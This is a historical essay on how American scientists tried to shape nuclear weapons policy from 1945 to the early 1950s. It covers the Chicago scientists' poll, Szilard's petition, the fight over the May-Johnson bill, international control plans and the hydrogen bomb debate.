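In July Compton had Farrington Daniels, a senior chemist at the laboratory, find out what the rest of the Chicago scientists thought. Daniels gave five options to eight section chiefs, who showed them to members of their groups, and each voter put a number in an envelope. He collected 150 votes, from about two-thirds of the academic staff he polled. His memorandum dates the vote to Thursday 18 July, which was a Wednesday, and JF Ptak Science Books (2008) puts it before the first bomb test on 16 July. Daniels (1945), in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, gave these results:

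| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Use the bomb in whatever way would most effectively bring a prompt surrender at the least cost to American forces | 23 | 15% |
| 2. Give a military demonstration in Japan, then another chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| 3. Give an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then another chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
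| 4. Make no military use of the bomb, but demonstrate it publicly | 16 | 11% |
| 5. Keep it as secret as possible and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

The second option was ambiguous. A "military demonstration in Japan" could mean a blast over an empty bay, an attack on a naval base, or the destruction of one city with a pause before the next. Compton's covering note in June had used the words "military demonstration" for an actual attack. Anyone who read the option that way could add the first two rows and report that 61 per cent of the scientists supported using the bomb on Japan. Someone who took it to mean a harmless blast could add the second, third and fourth rows and report that 83 per cent wanted a demonstration first.

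Daniels could not have known which meaning his 69 voters had in mind. Only 15 per cent chose immediate use without conditions, the option closest to the Interim Committee's recommendation. Hardly anyone wanted to keep the bomb secret, which the Franck Report had advised if an agreement looked hopeless.

### Szilard's petition

Szilard made his last attempt in a petition to Truman dated 17 July. He argued that atomic attacks on Japan could not be justified, at least until the United States had published its surrender terms in detail and given Japan a chance to accept them, but he did not ask the president to give up the bomb. He also warned that these bombs were only a first step and that there would be almost no limit to the power of later ones.

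The petition gathered 69 signatures at Chicago and 67 at Oak Ridge, the uranium plant in Tennessee, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017). Other counts put the Chicago total at 68. Gest, who signed at Oak Ridge, recalled in *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb* that scientists at both sites had been meeting to discuss the politics of the bomb well before the test.

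The petition never reached Truman, who was already in Europe for the Potsdam conference. Groves had it classified and made sure that the president did not see it, according to the Boston broadcaster WGBH. He was also keeping Szilard under surveillance. Szilard had thought it important for a large number of scientists to go on record against the bombing on moral grounds, whether or not they could stop it, but the classification prevented them from doing so publicly.

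### Who read what, and when

The Franck Report came ten days too late to influence the Interim Committee's recommendation of 1 June. Some historians think Truman met Byrnes later that day and accepted it, and Stimson's diary suggests that the matter was settled by 6 June.

Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June. One of Stimson's aides told him, falsely, that the secretary was out of town, so he left it with an assistant. The Interim Committee met again on 21 June and confirmed its advice. Five days later, Harrison sent Stimson a summary of the report's main arguments, as Burr (2005) documents in *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II*, but nobody knows whether Stimson read the report itself. Rabinowitch remembered feeling surrounded by "a kind of soundproof wall".

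Stimson's Interim Committee asked for the Panel's opinion and read it, and the government followed its advice on military use. But the committee had recommended an attack two weeks before the Panel reported, so the decision would almost certainly have been the same without the Panel's report. Groves later said that the purpose of the committee itself was "not so much to obtain its advice" as to show that men outside the army had shared in the decision. His recollections were often self-serving, but the dates fit this account.

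Both groups of scientists wanted the government to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it. The government partly did so, but the scientists seem to have had little influence on that decision. On 6 June, before either group had reported, Stimson and Truman had already discussed telling the Soviets after a successful test. On 21 June the Interim Committee recommended that Truman mention the weapon to Stalin, and he hinted at it at Potsdam, after the test had succeeded.

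High rank did not guarantee influence either. Ralph Bard had sat on the Interim Committee when it agreed to attack without warning. On 27 June he wrote that Japan should get a preliminary warning after all, but the plan did not change.

The Panel might have had real influence if it had recommended a demonstration. Four famous physicists whom the government had chosen for their judgement would have been harder to put off than Franck was, and the committee was meeting again five days later. Whether that would have been enough depends on how open the decision still was in June, which historians disagree about.

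### Was there a decision at all?

Truman later described the bombing as the most terrible decision a man ever had to make. Gar Alperovitz and Martin Sherwin think he made a real decision, choosing between diplomacy and several forms of war. Barton Bernstein thinks Truman inherited the assumption that America would use the bomb and never questioned it. Robert Norris thinks Truman simply decided not to interfere with existing plans. Burr presents these views without choosing among them. Groves said the president never issued a formal order naming a place and a date.

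If Alperovitz and Sherwin are right, Franck's arguments were relevant but never reached Truman. On Bernstein's account, delivering the petition would probably have changed nothing, because no one in power was considering whether to use the bomb.

Stimson did get Kyoto, the old capital, taken off the target list after objecting to bombing it and raising the matter with Truman more than once. So in July, someone who saw the president in person and asked for something specific could still change the plan.

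Wellerstein's reading of Truman's journal makes the scientists' failure look more serious. On 25 July Truman wrote that the target would be "a purely military one" and that he had told Stimson to spare women and children. Wellerstein thinks Truman believed this because he had misunderstood what Stimson told him about Kyoto, though many historians assume he was fooling himself. On 10 August, after the second bomb, Truman told his cabinet that he had ordered the atomic bombing to stop, because the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible. If Wellerstein is right, a plain description of what the bomb would do to a city might have mattered more to Truman than any argument about international control.

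### What the Franck committee got right

The committee's best forecast was that other nations would need three or four years to build a bomb. The Soviet Union tested its first after four. The arms race the committee predicted also came, and the talks on international control failed. Its estimate that a rival would draw level in eight to ten years was too pessimistic, since the Soviet Union was still far behind in long-range missiles in 1961.

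It is much harder to say whether bombing Japan without warning caused any of this. History News Network published an assessment that the bombings hastened the Soviet project. But the committee expected any revelation of the bomb to start a race unless nations agreed on control. Nobody can show that Stalin would have accepted inspectors after a demonstration in the desert.

The committee also thought that an arms race would probably lead to war, and that fear of retaliation would not reliably prevent a surprise attack. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. One reason may be fear of retaliation, which Frisch and Peierls had recommended in 1940 as the best protection. Another may be a taboo that grew out of what people learned from Hiroshima and Nagasaki, which is roughly the effect Arthur Compton had hoped for.

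The Panel moved closer to Franck's view after the war ended. On 17 August its four members wrote to Stimson that they could propose no effective military defence against atomic weapons, and that the nation's safety could rest only on "making future wars impossible".

The public first read the Franck Report in May 1946, after Rabinowitch had asked the army to declassify it. Censors removed several passages that revealed nothing technical, including the remark that the way America first revealed the bomb might be of "fateful importance". Wellerstein described the cuts in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)* (2012). The censors had scratched out one sentence so heavily that he could not read it until he found an original copy two years later. As far as he could tell, the scientists had written that a surprise attack might lead other nations to see the United States as "a nascent Germany".

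## Going public: the scientists' campaign after Hiroshima

While the bomb was secret, General Groves could stop a petition by classifying it. After Hiroshima everyone knew about the bomb, and the scientists could take their case to voters, newspaper editors and members of Congress, who didn't need a clearance to hear it.

The scientists argued that they should go public because officials held the secrets, but Congress controlled the budget and wrote the laws, and its members had to win elections. A president risks more politically by ignoring an angry public than by ignoring an adviser. Albert Einstein made the case in a fundraising letter for the Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists, a group Szilard had proposed to him in May 1946. "We believe that an informed citizenry will act for life and not for death," he wrote, in a passage quoted by Zia Mian, a physicist at Princeton.

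The campaigners also thought voters could judge nuclear policy without reading classified papers. Voters most needed to know two points that the Franck Report had already argued in secret. Einstein summarized them in December 1946: "There is no secret, and there is no defense" (quoted in Glaser, 2025, *How Scientists and Engineers Can Help Shape Technologies*).

### From local groups to a federation

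The scientists kept fairly quiet for two months after Hiroshima because the War Department had asked them to, but they were already forming associations at Chicago, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos. According to the Federation of American Scientists, William Higinbotham, who chaired the Los Alamos group, had decided to work against an arms race when he saw the first test in July.

The movement had some famous leaders, including the chemist Harold Urey and the physicist Edward Condon, but most of its members were young and unknown. Only six of the 23 delegates at its Washington office that November were 35 or older (Drueding, 2004, *The Natural Business of a Scientist*). Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence, who already had influence with the government, did not join.

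On 31 October 1945, scientists from every major Manhattan Project laboratory met in Washington to found the Federation of Atomic Scientists, which had a small office and one secretary. It became the Federation of American Scientists in 1946 and had nearly 2,500 members by 1948, according to the federation's *Our History*. An encyclopedia entry, *Federation of American Scientists*, estimates that the whole movement numbered roughly 3,000, a minority of American scientists, but that about nine in ten Manhattan Project scientists supported the federation's aims.

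The Chicago group started a newsletter in December 1945, which grew into the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, now best known for its Doomsday Clock. The army was still withholding the Franck Report, but the newsletter gave its founding editor, Eugene Rabinowitch, a place to publish the report's argument.

### The May–Johnson bill

These groups became lobbyists in response to a bill that Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced on 3 October 1945. Two lawyers working for the War Department had drafted it with the Interim Committee, and Truman wanted Congress to pass it quickly.

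The bill would have put atomic energy under a part-time commission, with a full-time administrator and deputy to run it day to day. It neither required nor forbade military officers in those two jobs. Herbert Anderson, a Los Alamos physicist who was visiting Chicago, reported that people there took it to mean that an army man would be administrator, a navy man would be deputy, and the part-time commissioners would leave the two of them in charge. The commission would also have had authority over any research involving fission, however small the experiment. Anyone who broke a security rule could get ten years in prison and a $100,000 fine.

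The scientists minded the bill's omissions even more. It made hardly any provision for peaceful uses of atomic energy and none for a future international agreement. Howard Curtis of the Oak Ridge group said a foreign scientist who read it would conclude that the Americans "are getting ready to bomb us in a big way".

Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence still backed the bill. In a telegram of 11 October they argued that the country needed a law at once so that research would not stall, and that experienced people had considered this one carefully. Oppenheimer also thought that international talks would need a domestic law to build on. He admitted to a congressional committee that he did not know much about the bill, but said that "a wise commission could operate with almost complete freedom" under it.

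That was true, but an unwise commission would have had the same freedom, and Oppenheimer could not pick the commissioners. Anderson guessed that "these worthy men were duped" and that they had never seen the text. According to a rumour that nobody ever confirmed, Groves had described the bill to them aloud and skipped the part about officers. A simpler explanation is that they trusted Groves, Bush and Conant after working with them for years.

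The wartime secrecy rules seem to have shaped the reaction among the rank and file too. Drueding found that opposition was fiercest at Chicago and Oak Ridge, where compartmentalisation had been strict. At Los Alamos, where it had been looser, people were more willing to believe Oppenheimer when he said he was working on improvements.

### How the scientists fought it

May allowed one day of hearings, on 9 October. All the main witnesses, including Groves, Bush and Conant, supported the bill. Szilard brought copies of the bill to Chicago at about the same time, and the group there met that evening. By the following Monday, several scientists were working out of a Washington hotel.

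The scientists met congressmen, gave interviews and protested against the bill's single hearing, which Szilard, Condon and Urey called a "shocking abuse of legislative discretion". According to TIME's *The Guilty Men*, some talked of breaking the army's security rules to force a showdown. The Chicago group got a law professor, Edward Levi, to criticise the bill. According to the National WWII Museum, the League of Women Voters, the Farm Bureau and a big trade union federation joined the scientists' side.

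May gave way and held a second day of hearings on 18 October. Szilard presented a petition in which scientists from Chicago and Oak Ridge pointed out that the commission could use its own security rules to hide anything its critics might object to. Arthur Compton, the only member of the wartime Scientific Panel who had not signed the telegram, also criticised the secrecy provisions. Oppenheimer still wanted the bill passed, with an amendment to protect research.

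Compton, though, disapproved of the campaign. He told his brother that "our scientific boys" had muddied the waters, and he wanted them to make clear that they spoke about politics as citizens rather than as scientists. He had a point. A physicist knows better than a senator how much uranium a bomb needs, but his training gives him no special insight into whether a general should sit on a commission. If scientists present both as expert findings and then disagree among themselves, as these did, the public may stop believing them about the uranium. But Oppenheimer's telegram was also a political opinion from famous physicists, and under Compton's rule people with less standing would have had to answer it.

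In the Senate, Arthur Vandenberg of Michigan held up the bill with a procedural manoeuvre. John Snyder, one of Truman's aides, sent the president a list of the bill's faults, including its neglect of peaceful research. By the end of the year Truman had withdrawn his support.

### What the McMahon Act gave and took back

Brien McMahon, a first-term senator from Connecticut, got the Senate to set up a special committee with himself as chairman and Condon as adviser. Its members spent much of November and December learning physics. On 20 December McMahon introduced his own bill, which was much closer to what the scientists wanted, and they spent the next seven months trying to keep it that way.

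| | May–Johnson bill, October 1945 | McMahon's bill, December 1945 | Atomic Energy Act, August 1946 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the programme | Part-time commission with a full-time administrator and deputy | Five full-time civilians | Five full-time civilians |
| Role of the military | Officers could hold the two top jobs | No formal committee | Military Liaison Committee with a route to the president; an officer heads the weapons division |
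| Secrecy | Ten years in prison for breaking a security rule, thirty if the offender meant to harm the country | Basic science free, related technical information restricted | Restricted data; death or life imprisonment possible if the offender meant to injure the country |

Groves objected to the weak security, the small military role and the plan to keep the weapons in civilian hands. He also thought that more eminent people would serve if the job were part-time. The Senate added the liaison committee after the January hearings, and the secrecy provisions followed that spring. The House wanted a military man on the commission itself, but according to TIME it gave in when the Senate negotiators, led by Vandenberg, refused. Truman signed the Act on 1 August.

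Scientists had protested against ten-year sentences, but the new law allowed execution. Its penalties for disclosure did at least apply only to offenders who intended, or had reason to believe, that the information would harm the United States or help another country. The campaigners had still lost the larger argument over secrecy, and the only question left was whether civilians or soldiers would guard the secret. TIME's *All Over Again* reported that the senators agreed America should keep it, even though scientists insisted there was none.

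The Act partly met the scientists' other complaint about May–Johnson. Section 8 provided that any later treaty on atomic energy would override conflicting parts of the law. But section 10 barred any exchange of information with other countries on industrial uses until the U.S. Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed.

### How much did the campaign change?

This is the best evidence so far of scientists changing a decision. In early October the bill had the backing of the president, the War Department and three of the country's most famous physicists, and its sponsor had closed the hearings after a day. It would probably have become law within weeks if nobody had objected publicly. Vandenberg and Snyder did much to stop it, but the public dispute gave them reasons and political cover, and it's hard to see who besides the scientists would have started it.

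It is less clear how much the victory achieved. The president would have appointed the commissioners under May–Johnson too, and Drueding, who is sympathetic to the movement, does not think the bill was an open attempt to impose military control. The civilian-run AEC went on building bombs. It kept physical custody of almost all of them under Truman, but the military held nearly all of them from Eisenhower's presidency onward, according to Wellerstein's entry *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* in The President and the Bomb.

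Some campaigners were soon disappointed. In the spring of 1948 Louis Ridenour, a physicist who had worked for the McMahon bill, wrote to the AEC's chairman to complain that the commission was afraid of upsetting conservative congressmen and the armed forces. Hewlett and Duncan's official history, *Atomic Shield*, calls his letter "stinging". The secrecy rules lasted longest. The government used its power to classify privately generated nuclear information as recently as 2001, according to Secrecy News' *Nuclear Secrecy* (2021).

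### The plan for an international authority

Most of the campaigners cared about domestic law mainly as a step towards international control. On international control, they lobbied for public support while insiders drafted the plan. In January 1946 the State Department gave the problem to a committee that included Bush, Conant and Groves and was chaired by Dean Acheson, the department's second-ranking official. The committee appointed five consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal, who ran a government electric power agency. Three of the others were company executives, and Oppenheimer was the only nuclear physicist.

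The consultants worked almost full time for seven weeks and visited Oak Ridge and Los Alamos. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) recalled that they had at first expected only to list some options and their drawbacks. Within a month they agreed on the essentials of one plan, and Oppenheimer had supplied its main idea.

The obvious approach was to ban bombs and send inspectors to check, but a country could build most of a bomb programme under such a ban by legally mining uranium and running reactors. Inspectors would have to work out whether its plutonium was for power stations or for weapons, and the country could expel them at any time.

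The consultants proposed instead that an international Atomic Development Authority own the dangerous operations, including uranium mines and the plants that made bomb fuel. Countries could still carry out safe activities, such as most research. But no government could run a uranium mine or a plutonium plant for any purpose, so the discovery of one would be a warning in itself, and nobody would need to argue about what it was for. The Authority would also develop atomic energy, which would give good scientists a reason to work there and keep its staff as knowledgeable as anyone trying to cheat.

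The plan was clever and more cautious than its reputation. The United States would hand over its knowledge in stages, with bomb design last. Acheson's committee estimated that the first disclosures might save a capable rival one of the five years it would need to build a bomb. The United States would eventually have to stop making bombs, but the plan did not fix when.

The report also had weaknesses. The consultants had some confidence in "denaturing", which meant mixing other material into nuclear fuel to make it hard to use in a bomb. The report came out on 28 March, and by 9 April doubts about denaturing had led Groves to call in a group of project scientists to consider it, according to a press release in the Department of State's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946). A warning is also useful only if someone acts on it, and the consultants deliberately left out what would happen to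 a country that broke the rules because they did not want to suggest that they distrusted the Soviet Union.

### Baruch's changes and the Soviet refusal

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present an American plan to the United Nations. Baruch disliked having to work from a document that the public had already read, but after some months he accepted most of it. His one major change was to add "immediate and certain" penalties for violators, which no member of the Security Council could veto.

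Baruch presented the plan on 14 June 1946. Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the reverse order, with a treaty banning nuclear weapons first and discussion of enforcement afterward. Gromyko also refused to give up the veto.

Moscow's objections to the American plan were understandable. Most members of the UN sided with the United States, so the veto was the Soviet Union's only protection against being outvoted. The plan would also have had foreigners running Soviet uranium mines while the Americans still had their bombs. Washington also worried about having to act first. It was demobilising its army while Soviet troops stayed in Europe, and Gromyko wanted it to give up the bomb before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was doing.

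Neither side changed its position. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, the Soviet Union abstained when the plan came to a vote on 31 December, and the plan had failed by early 1947.

### Could any version have worked?

Baruch gets a lot of the blame, and dropping his penalties would have removed one Soviet objection. But Gromyko rejected the proposals as a whole and in their parts, and the most intrusive part was the ownership scheme Baruch had inherited from Oppenheimer. A Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that his government wanted to pursue its own policies "without any interference or control from the outside". The aide concluded that even an American halt to bomb production would not persuade the Russians to accept inspection. He was generalising from one conversation, and he worked for Baruch, but the Soviet Union was then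 running a crash programme to build its own bomb.

American officials never tested his conclusion. They argued among themselves about the veto but did not consider compromising on the overall plan. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) lists seven control proposals made between July 1944 and June 1946, starting with Niels Bohr's. Bohr's was the only one that depended on talking to Stalin before the bomb existed, so it is the hardest to rule out. But the Soviet government would not let foreigners inspect its mines in 1946, and it probably would not have let them in two years earlier. Moscow was most likely to accept a plan without real inspection, which would have been worth very little to anyone else.

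The campaign could not have fixed this. It had worked on Congress because American voters could vote congressmen out of office, but they had no such power over Stalin.

### The movement's decline

The stalemate at the UN weakened the campaign, and fear of communism did more damage. In the summer of 1946 the scientists' public information body, the National Committee for Atomic Information, fired its director, Daniel Melcher. The committee gave other reasons, but Drueding concludes from FBI documents that it wanted to purge any possible communist influence.

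From 1947 onward, scientists who had been active in the movement or in left-wing causes found it harder to get clearances. Many still needed one for their work, even though going public had freed them from needing permission to speak. Condon, who had taught the senators physics and now headed the National Bureau of Standards, became the best-known case. The House Committee on Un-American Activities accused him of associating with spies. Nobody ever proved anything against him, but he remained under suspicion for the rest of his career.

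The scientists who remained in the movement grew careful. In internal memos, members were told to separate their political opinions from scientific facts. Compton had asked for roughly the same thing in 1945, but now people were doing it because they were frightened. By 1950 the movement had run out of money and political support and had largely shut down.

### What survived

The Federation of American Scientists, the Bulletin and civilian control of weapons production all outlasted the movement. The Federation still publishes, and its recent work includes *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026).

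Szilard took a different approach, suggesting in 1952 a lobby for peace in Washington, on the grounds that industrialists and trade unions already had theirs. In 1962 he founded the Council for a Livable World, one of the first political action organisations to concentrate on arms control, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Living Legacy of Council Founder Leo Szilard* (2015). The council raises money for candidates and sends scientists' arguments to Congress. Szilard had concluded that "the sweet voice of reason alone could not do the job" and that campaign contributions alone could not either, but that the two together might.

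## Arguing for stronger weapons: the hydrogen bomb to Star Wars

On 31 October 1945, the day other scientists founded their federation in Washington, Edward Teller wrote to Enrico Fermi about the much larger hydrogen bomb, which physicists then called the Super. Teller, a Hungarian refugee physicist, had spent most of the last year of the war working on it at Los Alamos. He wrote that if such a bomb was possible, "it is out of our powers to prevent it", and that he and Fermi could only delay it by some years. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989), a history of the scientists' quarrel over the Super, opens with this letter.

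The case for building a weapon you fear starts with the fact that a country cannot renounce it on a rival's behalf. If the Soviet Union could build the hydrogen bomb, American restraint would leave Stalin as its only owner, able to threaten any city without fear of an equal reply. If both countries had it, neither could use it without risking the same in return.

Some advocates also thought that American bombs were already keeping the peace. When the AEC asked the Princeton physicist John Wheeler to work on the hydrogen bomb, he was on sabbatical in Europe and didn't want to go. He raised his doubts over breakfast with Niels Bohr, who had once urged Roosevelt to share control of the atomic bomb. Bohr asked whether he imagined that Europe would now be free of Soviet control without that bomb, and Wheeler then left for Los Alamos.

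Teller also answered scientists with moral objections, writing in 1950 that their job was to find out how nature works, while the decision to build a hydrogen bomb belonged to the American people and their representatives. That is a respectable view, but he had spent the previous autumn pressing those representatives to build the bomb.

### The Super before 1949

The original plan was to ignite deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, with the heat of an atomic bomb. Deuterium cost cents per gram, and adding more of it would make the explosion bigger, with no upper limit. But it lost heat so quickly that it might never ignite. Tritium, a rarer form of hydrogen, ignites more easily, but it had to come from reactors, where every gram used up neutrons that could have made plutonium.

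By Teller's own count, only three senior physicists worked on the Super, the proposed hydrogen bomb, between 1947 and 1949, and he was one of them for about two months. Oppenheimer and Fermi had also changed their minds about the work repeatedly. They recommended it in 1944 and opposed it in late 1945. By 1947 Fermi was urging it again, and the Atomic Energy Commission's General Advisory Committee, chaired by Oppenheimer, was endorsing a slow programme.

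### The campaign for a crash programme

The first Soviet atomic test came in August 1949, roughly when American physicists had predicted, but it still shocked Washington. On 5 October Lewis Strauss, one of the five AEC commissioners, proposed developing the hydrogen bomb, with an effort as large as the wartime atomic bomb project if necessary. He made sure his memorandum reached the president and Senator Brien McMahon.

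Ernest Lawrence and his Berkeley colleague Luis Alvarez had separately reached the same conclusion. They flew to Los Alamos to talk to Teller, then went on to Washington. Over lunch on 10 October, they told McMahon that the Soviet Union might be ahead, partly because Peter Kapitza was an expert on the light elements. But Kapitza had quarrelled with the head of the Soviet bomb project and was no longer part of it.

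McMahon, who had sponsored the 1946 Atomic Energy Act and now chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, was repeating the Berkeley warning to the AEC within a week. David Lilienthal, the AEC's chairman, was less receptive. Alvarez remembered him turning his chair round and looking out of the window.

### What the General Advisory Committee advised

The AEC asked the GAC whether the country would use a Super, and whether one would be worth two, five or fifty existing bombs. Eight of the nine members met in Washington at the end of October. The ninth, Glenn Seaborg, was in Europe. He had written to Oppenheimer that he deplored the prospect but could not conclude that America should hold back. General Omar Bradley, who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told the meeting that the weapon's chief value would be psychological.

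The first part of the General Advisory Committee's 1949 report called for more bomb fuel, more atomic weapons for battlefield use, and continued work on the "booster", an atomic bomb that uses a little fusion to improve its efficiency. Herbert York, a physicist who later ran the laboratory that Teller wanted, stressed these recommendations in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* because critics had accused Oppenheimer of opposing nuclear weapons in general.

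The committee's technical objection to the Super was that only exploding one would show whether a design worked, and that this might take many tests. Even so, the members thought that a determined effort had a better than even chance of success within five years. Critics later charged that they were trying to kill the project by making it look impossible, but that estimate makes the charge less plausible.

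The military argument against the Super was that America's large stock of atomic bombs could do comparable damage in reply if the Soviet Union attacked with one. Lee DuBridge, a committee member and president of Caltech, compared the two weapons that December. The area a bomb destroys grows with the two-thirds power of its energy, so a bomb with 1,000 times the energy destroys only 100 times the area. For any realistic target, he thought, thirty atomic bombs would do about as well as one Super. Each Super would use fuel that could make four atomic bombs, and its tritium would take reactor time that could make four more. Allowing for other costs, he estimated that the Super was only two or three times cheaper for the same area of destruction.

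The committee's moral argument was that a hydrogen bomb, which would destroy hundreds of square miles, could only be for killing civilians on a vast scale. An atomic bomb could at least in principle hit a naval base. All eight members hoped to avoid developing the hydrogen bomb, but they disagreed about what to promise and set out their views in two annexes.

Oppenheimer, DuBridge, James Conant and three others signed the majority annex, which Conant wrote. It advised the United States never to produce the Super, whatever the Soviet Union did. The signers hoped this would set an example and put some limit on how total war could become. Fermi and Isidor Rabi signed the minority annex. They called the Super "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" and wanted to invite other countries to join a pledge not to build it. If another country broke the pledge, its first test would probably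 reveal the violation.

The two annexes disagreed about whether America would need the Super if the Soviet Union had one. The majority thought it would not, while the minority's conditional pledge implied that it would. Galison and Bernstein point out that neither group confronted the other on this, and that nobody explained why the committee had supported slow work on the Super until that September.

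### The advocates' replies

McMahon found the weakest point in the military argument against the Super. In a letter to Truman on 21 November, he asked why anyone should single it out for objection if it would accomplish no more than existing bombs. If it was destructive on a wholly new scale, he argued, it could surely decide a war. He saw no moral difference between burning 1,000 square miles with one explosion and burning the same area with 143 atomic bombs, or between Hiroshima and the fire raids on Hamburg and Tokyo.

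DuBridge had a good reply to the moral point. If America's position was already bad because it had atomic bombs, he asked, why not make it better rather than worse? The committee could also have answered that a weapon may add little to a large arsenal and still remove the last limit on how much a war can destroy. But McMahon was right that it is hard to object to a bomb as both unnecessary and uniquely terrible, and few officials would have found that distinction reassuring.

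Strauss (1949), in *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, wrote that a "government of atheists" would not give up the hydrogen bomb on moral grounds. He also corrected a fear the AEC had passed on to the president, that about ten of these bombs might dangerously pollute the earth's atmosphere, by citing new studies that put the number at many hundreds. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *The United States Military Position with Respect to the Development* (1949) called it "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the hydrogen bomb if America did not.

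The AEC's commissioners split three to two against the Super. Lilienthal (1949), in *Development of a "Super" Bomb*, sent Truman all their views and complained that several scientists had "become missionaries for the project". Strauss tried to settle the matter with Henry Smyth, the commission's only physicist, by writing him three questions. Smyth answered that the Russians could build the bomb and might reasonably be expected to try, but wrote "I don't know" when asked whether America could do without it.

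### Seven minutes

Truman gave the question to a committee of Lilienthal, Secretary of Defence Louis Johnson and Secretary of State Dean Acheson. Johnson wanted the bomb and Lilienthal did not, so Acheson's view mattered most. Acheson listened to Oppenheimer but was baffled, and asked a colleague how anyone could persuade a paranoid adversary to disarm "by example".

The president had also ordered government employees and advisers to say nothing in public. Scientists who opposed the bomb obeyed, and Rabi later regretted that the GAC's members had gone home after their October meeting and left the lobbying to the bomb's supporters. By 19 January 1950 Truman had read a longer paper from the Joint Chiefs and thought it made a lot of sense.

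The three men brought Truman their recommendation on 31 January, with Lilienthal reluctantly agreeing to it. According to an essay in The New York Review of Books, Truman asked whether the Russians could build a hydrogen bomb. They all nodded, and he said that in that case there was no choice. The meeting took seven minutes. The same day, Truman told Lilienthal to find out whether the bomb was technically feasible (Truman 1950, *Page 4 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files*). On 10 March, after the British physicist Klaus Fuchs had confessed to spying at Los Alamos, Truman secretly approved preparations to produce the bomb in quantity.

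The advocates clearly influenced the timing. Strauss, Lawrence, Alvarez and Teller brought a neglected project to a presidential decision within four months, and the Joint Chiefs gave their formal opinion only after the campaign was under way. It is much less clear that the advocates changed the result. Galison and Bernstein call Truman's choice virtually inevitable, given his inclinations and the pressure from Congress. In a poll at the time, 73 per cent favoured building the bomb and 18 per cent opposed it, though about half of those asked would have preferred to try for an agreement first.

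### Could America have tested Soviet intentions first?

The essay in The New York Review of Books argues that Truman made the right choice between the options he was given, but that nobody showed him a better one. The United States could have proposed to the Soviet Union that neither country test a hydrogen bomb. Neither could be sure its weapon worked without a test, and American aircraft had just detected the first Soviet atomic explosion by sampling the air over the Pacific, so the agreement would have needed no inspectors on Soviet soil. Laboratory work could have continued in case the agreement failed.

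Fermi and Rabi had come close to this, but no official is known to have asked them to develop the idea. McMahon attacked it. He had heard that a hydrogen explosion would leave no distinctive trace that distant instruments could detect, and he saw little use in learning that the Russians nearly had the bomb if America was too far behind to catch up.

York later answered the second point by comparing the two countries' actual tests. He concluded that the Americans could have matched the Soviet programme even if they had done nothing until the first Soviet thermonuclear test in August 1953. That Soviet device was a mixed design, and the Soviets did not test a true hydrogen bomb until November 1955, twenty months after America tested one that an aircraft could carry. America would also have had far more atomic bombs throughout. The essay accepts the technical argument, but argues that a president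 who had waited and then had to announce a Soviet hydrogen bomb would have suffered serious political damage.

Soviet work would almost certainly have gone ahead. Andrei Sakharov, who helped to design the Soviet bomb and had been working on the problem since 1948, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick or stupidity. This is strong evidence against the majority's hope of leading by example. It is weaker evidence against a test ban, because the Americans could have checked whether Stalin was complying. He might well have refused a ban, but the Americans would have lost little by finding out while none of them knew how to build the bomb. In 1952 a State Department panel that included Oppenheimer and Vannevar Bush tried to get the first American test postponed for this reason, and found no support.

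### Why the Teller–Ulam idea changed minds

By late 1950 the opponents seemed to be right about the physics. Calculations by Fermi and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam indicated that deuterium, once ignited, would not keep burning. The amount of tritium needed kept rising, and the AEC's new chairman, Gordon Dean, told Congress that building one hydrogen bomb might mean giving up a hundred or more atomic bombs. Ulam heard that the bad news once made Teller cry.

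Early in 1951 Ulam brought Teller a new idea, and Teller combined it with work of his own. The resulting design used an atomic bomb to compress the hydrogen fuel, whereas earlier designs had used one to heat it. An exploding atomic bomb gives off much of its energy as X-rays, which travel far ahead of the blast and could squeeze a separate charge of fuel before the blast destroyed it. Nuclei collide more often when they are packed closely, so more of the fuel fuses before it cools or flies apart.

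That removed most of the technical objections at once. In June Oppenheimer welcomed the design at a meeting in Princeton, and he later called it "technically sweet". Hans Bethe had refused to work on the Super in 1950, then agreed to consult after the Korean War began, still hoping it would prove impossible. He now joined in earnest, because he had always said he would help if the Russians might build one first, and Soviet physicists could find a practical design if Americans had.

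Bethe's change of position was consistent with what he had said before. Oppenheimer's is harder to defend, because the annex he signed had opposed building the hydrogen bomb even if the Soviet Union built one, and the new design did not make the bomb any less destructive. Opposing it on moral grounds had been easier when it looked expensive and might not work.

### A laboratory for Teller

Teller thought Los Alamos was moving too slowly, although he had spent only two weeks there in the six months before April 1952. He wanted a second weapons laboratory. Dean and Oppenheimer opposed the idea, but the Air Force liked it. The Air Force secretary, Thomas Finletter, already distrusted Oppenheimer, who had helped write a report urging less reliance on big bombers and their bombs. The Defense Department also pressed for a bigger effort. Its acting secretary, Foster, asked in *Intensification of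 the Thermonuclear Weapons Program* for a new high-level review because recent progress had been so significant. Time's *THE ATOM* describes a "hot Washington struggle" before the government gave way.

The laboratory opened in September 1952 at Livermore, California, as a branch of Lawrence's Berkeley laboratory, with York as its first director. It contributed little to the breakthrough Teller had wanted it for. Los Alamos built the first hydrogen device, which exploded that November, and Livermore's first two tests, in 1953, failed.

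Livermore's best work came later, when it designed a warhead light enough for the Polaris missile, which went to sea in submarines in 1960. An enemy could not find the submarines, so the United States could be sure of striking back and did not have to fire first. This is probably the strongest example of weapons designers making nuclear war less likely by building a better weapon. But the country now also had a second group of able people whose careers depended on designing and testing new weapons.

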